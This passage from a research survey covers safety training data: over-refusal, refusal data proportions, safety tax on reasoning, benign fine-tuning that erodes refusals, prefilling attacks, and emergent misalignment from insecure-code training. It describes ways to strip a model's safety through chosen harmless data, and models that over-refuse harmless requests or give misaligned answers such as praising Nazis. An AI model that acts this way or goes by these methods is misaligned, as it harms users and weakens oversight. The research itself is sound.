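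WildGuardMix's training set has 86,759 items, more than half of which are prompts without a response. For 17,821 synthetic prompts, harmful and harmless, language models wrote both a refusal and a compliant answer, because a classifier needs examples of every combination of prompt and response type. Half of these responses would be bad SFT data, since they comply with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones. The Tülu 3 team therefore had good reason to generate new responses with GPT-4o.

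### How contrastive pairs reduce over-refusal

A contrastive pair consists of a harmful request and a harmless one that looks like it. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) gives the example of "How do I blow up a house?" and "How do I blow up a balloon?"

A toy model shows why the balloon question helps. Suppose the probability of refusing depends on two features of a prompt. Let $s$ be 1 if the prompt contains a dangerous-sounding phrase such as "blow up", let $m$ be 1 if the request is actually harmful, and let both be 0 otherwise:

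$$P(\text{refuse})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(c+as+bm)}}.$$

At first, the training data contains only the house question ($s=m=1$), paired with a refusal, and ordinary requests ($s=m=0$), paired with answers. If $a$ and $b$ both start at zero, training raises them equally, because the dangerous phrase and the harm always occur together. Training might reach $c=-4$ and $a=b=4$. The model then refuses the house question 98% of the time and ordinary requests 2% of the time. For the balloon question ($s=1$, $m=0$), the exponent is zero, so the model refuses half the time.

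When the balloon question is added with a helpful answer, training lowers $a$, and $b$ has to rise so that the model still refuses the house question. With $a=0$ and $b=8$, the model refuses the house question 98% of the time and the balloon question 2%.

A real model has far more than two features, but Jiang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they left out parts of WildJailbreak. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on different parts of the dataset, each combined with 300,000 general examples from which they had removed refusals. All figures in the table are percentages, and lower is better.

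| Safety data added | Complies: direct harmful | Refuses: direct harmless look-alikes | Complies: disguised harmful | Refuses: disguised harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 8.4 | 71.0 | 0.8 |
| All four parts | 3.1 | 8.8 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Harmful parts only | 5.7 | 10.0 | 0.2 | 54.4 |
| Direct parts only | 1.9 | 6.4 | 57.5 | 1.2 |
| Disguised parts only | 20.8 | 6.8 | 2.5 | 2.8 |

When trained without harmless examples, the model refused 136 of the 250 disguised harmless test prompts. It refused only 4 when trained on all four parts of the data, but its compliance with disguised harmful requests rose slightly, from 0.2% to 1.7%.

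The harmless examples made little difference for direct requests, probably because the general data already contained enough plain questions with plain answers. It probably contained few elaborate role-plays or other disguises, so without the harmless examples, a disguise would almost perfectly predict harm in the training mixture.

General harmless data is therefore not enough. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes a method that extracts the cues associated with refusal from the harmful training requests and matches harmless examples to those cues. Models trained with these examples refused far fewer harmless requests than models trained with harmless examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The method also needed fewer harmless examples than earlier methods.

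Such pairs are harder to collect when the model being trained writes the answers. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model wrote four responses to each disguised harmless prompt, and the prompt stayed in the dataset if at least one response was not a refusal. The model refused in 17.5% of its responses. If those refusals had been spread randomly across prompts, about 99.9% of the prompts would have stayed ($1-0.175^4$), but only 91% did. The model refused the other 9% all four times, and these prompts account for about half of its refusals. The filter therefore removes many of the prompts that the model most needs to learn to answer.

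### How much refusal data is enough?

Early work suggested that a small share of safety data has a large effect. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues mixed up to 2,000 safety examples into 20,000 general ones. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), they found that about 5% refusal examples was often enough for a model to respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. Later experiments have used similar proportions. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) has 200 safety examples in a set of 2,000, and *FalseReject* (2025), a dataset meant to reduce over-refusal, also makes up a tenth of its training mixtures.

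Models need more data to learn to handle disguised requests. Jiang and colleagues found that 2,000 WildJailbreak examples made a large difference, but they needed up to 60,000, alongside 150,000 general examples, to exceed 95% on a score that rewards both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

Careful selection can reduce the number of safety examples needed. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), reasoning models complied with 19–38% of attacks before safety training and 1.0–2.5% after training on 40,000 WildJailbreak examples. Training on 700 chosen examples worked about as well. Reaching similar safety took 5,616 examples when a language model judge selected them and 21,566 when simple rules did. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026), the best balance came from combining 1,200 safety examples with 1,200 harmless examples to counter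 over-refusal.

Once a dataset has enough refusals, adding more can mainly increase over-refusal. Kim and Kim fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 1,024 general examples and between 256 and 2,048 harmful requests. In one version, the responses were bare refusals, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request". In another, they explained what was wrong with the request without apologizing or stating a refusal. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests from the AdvBench test and how often it answered harmless requests from XSTest that resemble harmful ones.

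| Safety examples | Bare refusals: harmful | Bare refusals: harmless | Explanations: harmful | Explanations: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 3% | 48% | 2% | 71% |
| 512 | 0% | 32% | 2% | 75% |
| 1,024 | 1% | 24% | 3% | 71% |
| 2,048 | 1% | 16% | 2% | 70% |

With bare refusals, the first 256 examples produced nearly all of the safety gain, and the next 1,792 cut the rate of answering harmless questions by two thirds. The judge counted any answer to a harmless question that included a disclaimer as a refusal, so users might find the models less restrictive than the absolute figures suggest. The trend is still clear and appears in all four base models that Kim and Kim tested, though it is weaker in Mistral and Gemma than in Llama and Qwen.

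More safety data can make a model less safe if the data is poor. *DataRx* (2026) varied the share of safety data while fine-tuning chat models on grade-school mathematics. A small amount of data from the Aegis dataset greatly reduced successful attacks, but larger amounts sometimes increased them again. With the BeaverTails dataset, safety got worse as the share grew. The paper suggests that noisy examples explain the BeaverTails result and narrow coverage explains the Aegis result, but it did not isolate either cause.

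Training a model to refuse one kind of request can also make it refuse many others, including harmless ones. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful political requests, using responses the model generated itself. Its refusal rate on such requests rose from 9% to 85%, and its rate of unsafe responses on broader tests fell from 26% to 0.1%. But the share of harmless XSTest questions it refused rose from 2% to 74%.

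### Repetitive refusals

Refusals tend to sound alike. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that only 4.8% of two-word sequences in the responses of WildJailbreak, a safety dataset, were distinct, compared with 20.5% in general instruction data. Some of this repetition probably comes from reusing one refusal for several disguised versions of a request. WildGuardMix, another safety dataset, was less repetitive, with 15.2% of sequences distinct, perhaps because several models wrote its responses.

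Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on Tülu 3 data with different shares of safety examples. The false refusal rate on XSTest rose from 63% with no safety data to 74% with 10% and 84% with 40%. It dipped to 81% with 70%, then reached 97% with safety data alone. Jiang and colleagues measured 8.4% on the same test for a larger model without refusal data, so the 63% starting rate is strangely high, and the direction of the change is more informative than the rates themselves.

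The team also examined the residual stream, the vector that each layer of the network updates in turn. As the share of safety data grew, the main directions of variation in these vectors moved away from those of the model trained without safety data. When the team added a loss term that penalizes variation concentrated in a few directions, false refusals fell by 35 percentage points, and the model still rejected 98% of unsafe prompts. This suggests that the internal change contributes to over-refusal. However, the experiment can't show that repetition caused this change, because raising the share of safety data adds refusals as well as repetition.

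Kim and Kim used the same 256 harmful requests in each fine-tuning dataset and changed only the responses. When each response began with a refusal statement followed by an explanation, the Llama model answered 39% of harmless XSTest questions. Varying the refusal statement among 15 wordings raised this to 55%, and removing the statement raised it to 71%.

A uniform opening makes the model answer fewer harmless questions, even if the opening contains no refusal. When every explanation in the training data began with "Thank you for asking!", the model answered only 44% of the harmless questions. Apparently the model had learned to associate dangerous-sounding words with this opening, and the opening with a lecture about harm.

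In another test, they added the refusal statement only to the roughly 51 responses whose requests contained a particular word. When the word was "shoot", the share of harmless questions about shooting that the model answered fell from 88% to 72%, while the shares for drugs and stealing were unaffected. However, the model answered fewer harmless questions about money whichever word they chose.

Explanations worked best when they named the requested act. "Counterfeiting money is illegal" teaches a model more about what is dangerous than "this kind of behavior is illegal", and models trained on such specific explanations answered 80% of XSTest. Dropping the refusal statement made models slightly less safe. Compliance rose from 2% to 6% on MaliciousInstruct, another test of harmful requests, though average compliance barely changed on four tests with disguised requests. Meta's own chat version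 of Llama 3.1 8B, which had full post-training, over-refused slightly less, answering 85% of XSTest, but complied with slightly more harmful requests, at 7% of AdvBench.

### Costs in other languages

Most safety data is in English, and its effects on other languages are uneven. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, compared safety-trained models with versions that lacked the safety training. They translated harmless but sensitive-sounding questions into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, and had a judge model choose the more helpful of the two answers. Their "safety cost" for a language $L$ is

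$$\text{Cost}_L=P(\text{judge prefers the version without safety training}\mid L).$$

If safety training had no effect, the judge would still prefer each version about equally often, so the baseline for this measure, rather than zero, is 50% minus half the share of ties.

The main comparison used four released chat models, each with and without the direction in its internal activations that controls refusal. Safety training reduced helpfulness more in other languages than in English for Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma 3 27B, and the gap was smaller for Llama 3.3 70B. Much of the loss did not come from refusals. On two of the three question sets, the original and altered models refused about equally often, but the original models' answers were less practical and less thorough.

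Qwen3-32B showed the opposite pattern, with a penalty of 57.4% in English and an average of 47.9% across four other languages. Yoon and colleagues explain the smaller penalty outside English as a failure of protection, since the model's safety training has less effect there.

Only one of their experiments controls the training data. They fine-tuned two copies of the Qwen3-8B base model on the same 60,000 multilingual instructions. One copy also got 20,000 English safety examples based on the Olmo 3 recipe, and the other got another 20,000 ordinary multilingual instructions. The cost was 57.9% in English but 39.5–43.8% in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai. They left out Korean because the models produced broken Korean text.

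This control supports the explanation for Qwen3, but not the study's broader conclusion that over-refusal affects speakers of other languages more. Training on English safety data alone caused more over-refusal in English than in other languages. Qwen2.5 and Gemma show the opposite pattern, which must depend on something else in those models or their training, and their developers have not published the safety data. A model's over-refusal score in English can therefore overstate or understate over-refusal in other languages.

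### The safety tax on reasoning models

Removing safety data from Tülu 3 brought no clear gain in other skills, which suggests that a large general mixture can include safety data with little loss elsewhere. The loss can be much larger when developers add safety data in a separate stage, after a model has learned to reason at length. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) named this loss. The safety tax is the alignment tax measured on reasoning alone, and under the definition in *SAVeR²* (2026) it is zero if the reasoning score doesn't fall.

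Huang and colleagues trained two reasoning models on direct refusals, which lowered the models' reasoning accuracy by 15.16 and 14.64 points. Training on SafeChain, a dataset in which the model reasons before it gives a safe answer, lowered accuracy less but left the models less safe than direct refusals did. *STAR-1* (2025) describes SafeChain as improving refusals without impairing reasoning, but Huang and colleagues found significant losses on three benchmarks.

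One response has been to use very small datasets that include reasoning. *STAR-1* introduced a curated set of 1,000 safety examples, inspired partly by evidence that 817 well-chosen problems can teach strong mathematical reasoning. *R1-ACT* (2025) describes a small set of safety reasoning chains on which an 8-billion-parameter model can be trained in 90 minutes with a single GPU. The 700 examples in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* preserved reasoning better than the larger selections. But that comparison used two multiple-choice tests, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge, and a model could keep its score on them while losing some ability to work through long mathematical problems.

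Using a small dataset probably doesn't remove the safety tax on its own. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes the tax to a mismatch between the safety responses, which usually come from another model or from people, and what the model being trained would write itself. Its method rewrites the responses to be closer to the model's own distribution. Compared with ordinary SFT, this improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% for direct refusals and by 21.2% for the R1-ACT data. The second figure implies that ordinary SFT on R1-ACT still caused a substantial loss in reasoning accuracy, despite the data's short reasoning chains.

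Larger mismatches also came with larger losses. De la Fuente and Conmy found the same relation with data unrelated to refusals, so the safety tax may have less to do with safety than its name suggests. Training on cooking answers from an ill-matched teacher might cause a loss too. *SAVeR²* instead uses SFT only as a warm-up to teach the model to reason about safety, then applies reinforcement learning with checkable rewards on examples of moderate difficulty.

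### Responses that start badly and recover

Refusal data also has a gap that more examples of the same kind can't fill. In *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), the authors cite earlier work by Qi and colleagues for the hypothesis that safety training mostly changes the probabilities of a response's first few tokens. The form of the data makes this plausible. In an ordinary example, a refusal $r$ directly follows the harmful request $x$, and training lowers

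$$-\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x).$$

The model is never trained on a harmful answer that is already under way. If it starts to comply, by chance or because an attacker supplied the opening words, the text so far resembles a helpful answer, so the model will most likely continue to comply.

A safety recovery example fills this gap. Its response begins with the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer, $h_{\le k}$, and then breaks off and declines. Training lowers

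$$-\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x,\,h_{\le k}).$$

Here the opening serves as part of the prompt. The developer can leave the opening's tokens out of the loss, so that the model learns to recover from a bad start without learning to produce one. Varying $k$ teaches the model to stop at different points. For the question about blowing up a house, the response might begin as if to list materials, then switch to a refusal to continue and a suggestion to contact a licensed demolition firm.

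Jiang and colleagues found responses in the older Tülu 2 mixture that first refused a harmful request and then fulfilled it. They removed all refusals from the mixture before adding their own data, because a model can't learn to refuse coherently from such examples.

Li and colleagues tested a related idea on models with 1.7 billion parameters. Their baseline was trained on an English subset of Tülu 3 that included WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix. It refused nearly all direct harmful requests but often continued a compliant answer when an attacker supplied its opening words, as the hypothesis predicts. Kim and Kim provide indirect support. Training with refusal statements made the model's choice of first token more certain than training with explanations alone, on both harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes.

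Li and colleagues inserted short safety verdicts, rather than recovery examples, between passages of text in both the pretraining and the SFT data. The model learned to judge its own output about every hundred words and to stop after an "unsafe" verdict. In a small artificial setting with invented drugs and effects, attacks that supplied the start of the model's answer succeeded 7.6% of the time, compared with 30.6% for a model trained on the same data without verdicts.

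Adding the verdicts only after pretraining helped less. That version recognized 80% of unsafe responses, compared with 91% for the version also trained on verdicts during pretraining. Its "unsafe" verdicts were right slightly more often, though (98% against 95%). Most SFT data covers too narrow a range of text to teach a small model to recognize harm halfway through an answer. The version trained on verdicts only after pretraining improved quickly as model size increased to 4 billion parameters, so larger models may depend less on verdicts in pretraining.

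## Can harmless data make a model less safe?

Companies often take a chat model that already has safety training and fine-tune it on their own examples, such as customer-service conversations. None of these examples show the model helping with crimes, yet it may refuse fewer harmful requests afterwards. This change is narrower than emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can follow training on bad examples, because the model only starts answering requests it used to decline.

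### The first experiments

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, documented the effect in Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. They fine-tuned both models separately on Alpaca and on Dolly, a similar instruction dataset. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 score the responses for harmfulness from 1 to 5. After one pass through Alpaca, the share of responses with the top score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. Dolly raised it to 23.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 12.1% for Llama 2.

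Lower learning rates (smaller updates to the parameters) and larger batches generally preserved more of the safety training. Refusals about malware and fraud weakened more than most. Qi and colleagues suggested two possible causes but tested neither. The model might forget its safety training, or training it to be helpful might conflict with keeping it harmless.

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, looked for the harmless examples that do the most damage. They removed harmful entries and refusals from Alpaca and Dolly, then ranked the remaining examples by their resemblance to known harmful ones. One measure of resemblance used gradients, which give the direction in which an example moves the parameters during training. After one training step on example $z$ with learning rate $\eta$, the loss on another example $z'$ falls by about

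$$\ell(z';\theta)-\ell(z';\theta')\approx\eta\,\langle\nabla\ell(z;\theta),\nabla\ell(z';\theta)\rangle,$$

where $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the parameters before and after the step. If $z'$ is a harmful answer and the product is positive, training on the harmless $z$ makes the harmful answer more likely. A second measure compared the model's internal activations at the end of each response.

Llama 2 gave fully harmful responses to 13.0% of test requests after training on 100 random Alpaca examples. The rate was 66.5% after training on the 100 examples whose gradients were closest to those of harmful examples, and 71.0% when the 100 were chosen by their activations instead. After training on 100 openly harmful examples, the rate was 65.8%.

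Many of the selected examples were lists or mathematics problems. Rewriting the responses in a random selection as lists raised the rate from 13.0% to 55.5%, so format can matter even when the content is harmless. This fits the hypothesis that safety training mostly affects a response's first few tokens, because a list opens very differently from a refusal.

The same ranking can help a developer choose safer data. After training on the 100 GSM8K problems that least resembled harmful examples, the model gave harmful responses 19.4% of the time, compared with 41.0% after training on random problems. Its accuracy on GSM8K was 19.2% with the selected problems and 21.0% with the random ones, but the original model already scored 18.4%, so neither set improved its accuracy much.

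### Safety Offset Learning

A newer explanation concerns the difference between the response a model would have given and the one it is trained to give. Suppose a model would refuse a harmless question because the wording sounds dangerous. If the training response answers the question, training moves the model from refusal to compliance, just as a harmful example would. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether this change carries over to requests that really are harmful.

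The SafeOff dataset was built from 1,000 examples in a cleaned version of Alpaca. The prompts were reworded to make the model more likely to refuse, but the original answers were kept. One prompt asks about the differences between "these two malicious computer programs", and the answer explains what a virus and a worm are. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B refused 34.2% of the reworded prompts.

The team fine-tuned three chat models on SafeOff and on several comparison sets, including one from Qi and colleagues that casts the model as an absolutely obedient agent. They used Llama Guard, a classifier for harmful content, to check every dataset. A judge model then scored responses to harmful requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help). The scores below are averages over three tests.

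| Training data | Examples flagged as harmful | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful examples | 100% | 4.08 | 3.97 | 3.82 |
| SafeOff | 0.0% | 2.60 | 2.78 | 2.01 |
| Alpaca examples chosen as in He and colleagues | 0.0% | 1.46 | 1.90 | 1.16 |
| Obedient-agent examples | 5.0% | 1.58 | 1.35 | 1.27 |
| Ordinary cleaned Alpaca | 0.6% | 1.41 | 1.39 | 1.07 |

Llama Guard flagged nothing in SafeOff, but compared with ordinary Alpaca, SafeOff raised harmfulness scores by between a third and just over half as much as openly harmful data did. Refusals fell more than harmfulness rose. On AdvBench, one of the three tests, 94% of the 8-billion-parameter Llama's responses contained no refusal phrase, yet their average score was 2.82, so many of them must have given little or no real help.

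The best evidence for the explanation comes from four versions of a 100-example dataset. They had the same source questions and answers, and differed only in how likely the wording was to make the model refuse. Before training, the model refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the prompts in the four versions. After training, its harmfulness scores on AdvBench were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03, compared with 1.00 for the original wording. The team trained only one model on each version.

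A large gap did not always make the model less safe. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues added alarming words to harmless prompts. When the words always came at the end, the model initially refused 94% of these prompts, but after training, only 5% of its responses to harmful requests lacked a refusal phrase. When the position of the words varied, the model initially refused 91% of the prompts, and 69% of its later responses to harmful requests lacked a refusal phrase. The team attributes the difference to a shortcut, in which a model can learn to ignore words in a fixed place without changing how it treats other requests.

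One important control failed. The team paired the reworded SafeOff prompts with refusals instead of answers, to check that the prompts alone did not cause the damage. The resulting models refused every harmful request, but they also refused 66.5% or 100% of ordinary harmless instructions, depending on how varied the training refusals were. Because the models refused so indiscriminately, this control can't show whether the damage came from training on answers rather than refusals.

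The explanation also doesn't account well for the earlier results. The Alpaca examples chosen for their resemblance to harmful data weakened the larger Llama model's safety, although the model had refused only 2% of their prompts before training. Ordinary datasets contain few prompts that a model would refuse, and a small share of SafeOff examples had little effect. When SafeOff made up half of a 1,000-example dataset, the smaller Llama model answered 15% of harmful requests without a refusal phrase, compared with 94% after training on SafeOff alone.

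Something besides SafeOff's share of the data also affects the rate. When the team kept all 1,000 SafeOff examples and added 1,000 dialogue summaries, SafeOff again made up half of the data, but the rate was 86%. With 1,000 mathematics problems instead, it was 81%. These runs had twice as many SafeOff examples as the earlier one, and the added data was narrower, so either difference could explain the higher rates.

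### Forgetting, similarity or a shift towards compliance?

If fine-tuning made a model forget which requests are harmful, its activations should no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* using probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations. They trained the probes on eight chat models and applied them unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions. In 84 of these, compliance with harmful requests had risen by at least 10 percentage points.

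The team measured how well a probe separated the two kinds of request as

$$d'=\frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ is the average probe score for each kind of request and $\sigma$ is their pooled standard deviation. At the last token of the request, all 138 versions kept at least 97% of the original separation, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the last token before the answer, the median was 38% in the models with weakened refusals and 87% in the others. The more a model's compliance had risen, the less separation remained there.

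So the models probably still encode that a request is harmful, but this information has less effect on the answer. The evidence is limited because a probe can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. On requests from datasets the probes had not seen, models with weakened refusals also lost some separation at the end of the request, keeping a median of 84%.

Models also start refusing again after very little safety training, which suggests they had not forgotten what counts as harmful. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned all the parameters of Llama 3.1 8B on 100 Alpaca examples. Its rate of unsafe responses to harmful requests rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. In similar experiments, ten safety examples brought the rate down to 0%. A model could hardly relearn what counts as harmful from ten examples, though one that had learned to refuse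 nearly everything would also score 0%.

They also copied activations from the model before fine-tuning into the fine-tuned model. Copying the final layer's activations restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing, which they took as evidence that the final layer controls the loss of refusals. But those activations almost completely determine the next token, so copying them would restore the preference no matter where in the network the loss began.

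Full fine-tuning also damaged the model's general abilities. Its score on the knowledge test MMLU fell from 68.6 to 55.0 after only 100 examples. With LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters, the damage was more specific to safety. After 5,000 examples, the MMLU score was still 65.3, but the model gave unsafe responses to 44.8% of harmful requests, up from 2.4% after 100 examples.

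Harmless data's similarity to harmful data seems to affect how much it reduces safety. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned on the 100 examples whose gradients were least similar to those of harmful examples, the unsafe-response rate was 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for a random selection. With a different ranking method, the least similar examples sometimes did more damage than random ones. In earlier work by He and colleagues, the least similar Alpaca examples produced a rate of 3.8% on Llama 2, so the benefit of choosing dissimilar examples depends on the model or the training settings.

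The evidence on data format is also mixed. In Cao and colleagues' LoRA experiments on seven models, Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 runs, Dolly in 18 and a dataset of coding instructions in 15. GSM8K weakened them in only one of the seven models, and medical exam questions in none. So although mathematics data was riskier than general instructions for Llama 2, that isn't always the case.

A general shift towards compliance fits these results better. Nearly all of the many kinds of request in Alpaca are followed by an answer, so a model can learn from it to answer whatever it is asked, whereas GSM8K teaches it to answer only one kind of question. The probe results are consistent with this account. After training, harmful requests looked more like harmless ones just before the answer began, and this change was largest for the requests that the model went on to fulfil. But Cao and colleagues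 did not test whether the change causes the compliance.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) describes another explanation, called elasticity. Because a model has seen far more pretraining text than safety data, further training may pull it back towards its earlier behaviour. Elasticity alone would predict damage from almost any additional training, but training on mathematics and medical questions has only a small effect.

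The gap explanation is a more specific version of the idea that training shifts the model towards compliance. It predicts that the most damaging examples are those the model would have refused. This fits the results for SafeOff, but ordinary Alpaca can do damage even though it contains few such examples. Training settings also matter. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, ordinary Alpaca barely affected Llama 3.1 8B. Cao and colleagues used twice the learning rate in their LoRA runs, and general instruction data raised the same model's compliance from 0.7% to between 34% and 59%.

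### Replaying the safety data

The usual remedy is to replay safety examples during fine-tuning, but this was only partly successful in an early test. When Qi and colleagues added 250, 500 or 1,000 safety examples to Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of fully harmful responses fell from 31.8% to around 20%, still well above the 5.5% rate before fine-tuning.

The model's original safety training data might work better, but developers rarely publish it. *GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) has the model write a substitute before the new fine-tuning begins. The model writes requests on safety topics and answers them, and the researchers remove requests that are trivial, garbled, repeated or off-topic. A second model then flags unsafe answers, usually less than 10% of the total. The researchers replace these with safe answers rather than discard the examples, because the examples show where the model's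 safety training is weakest.

Finally, the team mixes the substitute data with the new task data. If the substitute data makes up a share $r$ of the mixture, training minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[-\log P_{\theta'}(y\mid x)\right]+\frac{r}{1-r}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{substitute}}\left[-\log P_{\theta'}(y\mid x)\right],$$

where $\theta'$ are the parameters being trained. The default is $r=0.1$, which gives the second term a weight of one ninth.

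Fang and colleagues fine-tuned four models on five tasks, including mathematics and medical questions. The table shows the average percentage of harmful responses on four safety tests, with 10% safety data from different sources. Aegis and BeaverTails are public safety datasets.

| Model | No safety data | Aegis | BeaverTails | GR-SAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.95 | 2.53 | 14.01 | 0.50 |
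| Llama 3 8B | 6.28 | 3.62 | 31.60 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.41 | 11.78 | 42.21 | 10.70 |
| Mistral 7B | 45.54 | 12.81 | 43.42 | 13.68 |

OLMo 2 is the only one of these models with published safety data. Replaying that data gave 0.60%, so the substitute worked about as well. BeaverTails, which also did poorly in *DataRx*, made three of the four models much less safe.

How closely the substitute matches the original depends on both the requests and the answers. If $D_s$ and $\hat D$ are the original and substitute distributions of requests, and $\mu_s$ and $P_\theta$ the corresponding distributions of answers, the total mismatch is

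$$D_{\text{KL}}(D_s\,\|\,\hat D)+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_s}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\mu_s(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right].$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The team argues that both terms are small. However, on a scale from 0 to 1 measuring similarity to the original data, the substitute requests for OLMo 2 scored 0.455 and the answers 0.646. Public datasets scored about 0.29 and 0.24, respectively, so the substitute is closer to the original but still differs considerably from it.

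For Llama 3, most of the benefit came from the corrected answers. The model's own uncorrected data reduced the rate of harmful responses only from 6.28% to 5.91%. Removing the unsafe answers from that data brought the rate to 4.99%, and replacing them with safe ones brought it to 0.58%. For this model, GR-SAP is therefore closer to a new round of safety training than to replay.

Adding more substitute data can also make a model less safe. When its share rose from 10% to 30% in training on GSM8K, Llama 3's harmful-response rate on one safety test rose from 0.86% to 8.07%. The method also lowered some of Mistral's task scores, from 82.4% to 73.1% on WinoGrande, a test of pronoun resolution, and from 56.9% to 52.7% on medical questions. The team did not measure over-refusal, so some of the safety gains may come from refusing harmless requests.

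### Unfamiliar facts and fabrication

Harmless data can also make a model less truthful, even when every statement in it is correct. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, studied training on facts that a base model did not know. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S each factual question many times, varying the example questions in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the correct answer. They then built equal-sized training sets with different shares of unknown facts.

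The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. As it learned them, it gave more wrong answers to other questions. A linear formula described the relationship well:

$$\text{accuracy}\approx 36.9+7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|}-8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}.$$

Here $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown training facts that the model has learned so far, and $|D|$ is the size of the training set. Learning an unknown fact did about as much harm as learning a known fact did good.

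Longer training therefore did more damage. A model trained only on unknown facts had a test accuracy of 37.5% when training stopped at the best point, but 25.8% after 50 passes through the data. Between those points, its accuracy on questions that the base model had answered reliably fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Removing unknown facts from mixed training sets prevented most of the damage from long training and did not reduce the best accuracy. This matters for data from a teacher model, because a large teacher has usually learned many facts that a smaller student hasn't.

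Researchers have proposed different reasons for the effect. One is that a model trained to state facts it has no basis for may learn to guess. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarizes evidence that fine-tuned models respond to unfamiliar questions in the style of the unfamiliar examples they were trained on. It also cites a finding that newly learned answers become more probable in unrelated contexts.

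More recent evidence suggests that new facts interfere with similar ones already stored in the model. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports that accuracy on other questions stayed stable when the training data contained only known facts. Self-distillation, which keeps the model's outputs close to those it gave before fine-tuning, cut the loss of known facts from about 15 percentage points to 2, and the model still learned new ones. Freezing some parameters protected known facts about equally well, but the model learned fewer new ones. These results concern questions the model could answer before training. A habit of guessing would show up most clearly on questions it never could answer, so interference and guessing may both contribute to fabrication.

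## What happens when a small part of the data is harmful?

While harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, harmful data on even a single narrow subject can change its behavior on almost any subject. Betley, Tan and colleagues reported this effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), and most later work reuses their data and test questions.

### The insecure-code experiment

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering requests for help with Python. In each one, the assistant gave code with a security flaw that the user had not asked for, and did not warn the user. The resulting model misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026).

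The standard test has eight open-ended questions, including how to make a quick buck and what the model would do as ruler of the world. A judge model rates each answer's alignment and coherence from 0 to 100. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and 65% of the time when the prompts evoked a coding context.

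Betley and colleagues also trained two control models. One was trained on secure code written for the same requests. The other was trained on the same insecure code, but the users in its training data explicitly requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither model became broadly misaligned on the standard questions, so the insecure code can't be the whole cause. Betley and colleagues suggested that training on a response causes broad misalignment when the response implies bad intentions.

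The effect also occurs with data other than code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers. Training on incorrect answers in any of these subjects made GPT-4o misaligned, and training on correct ones did not. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on incorrect car advice listed robbing a bank first. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones, and a developer is more likely to overlook them.

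A version of GPT-4o without safety training became misaligned to a similar degree, so the loss of safety training is probably not the main cause. Data that isn't obviously harmful can also cause misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) produced some misalignment with a dataset of unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos.

### The persona account

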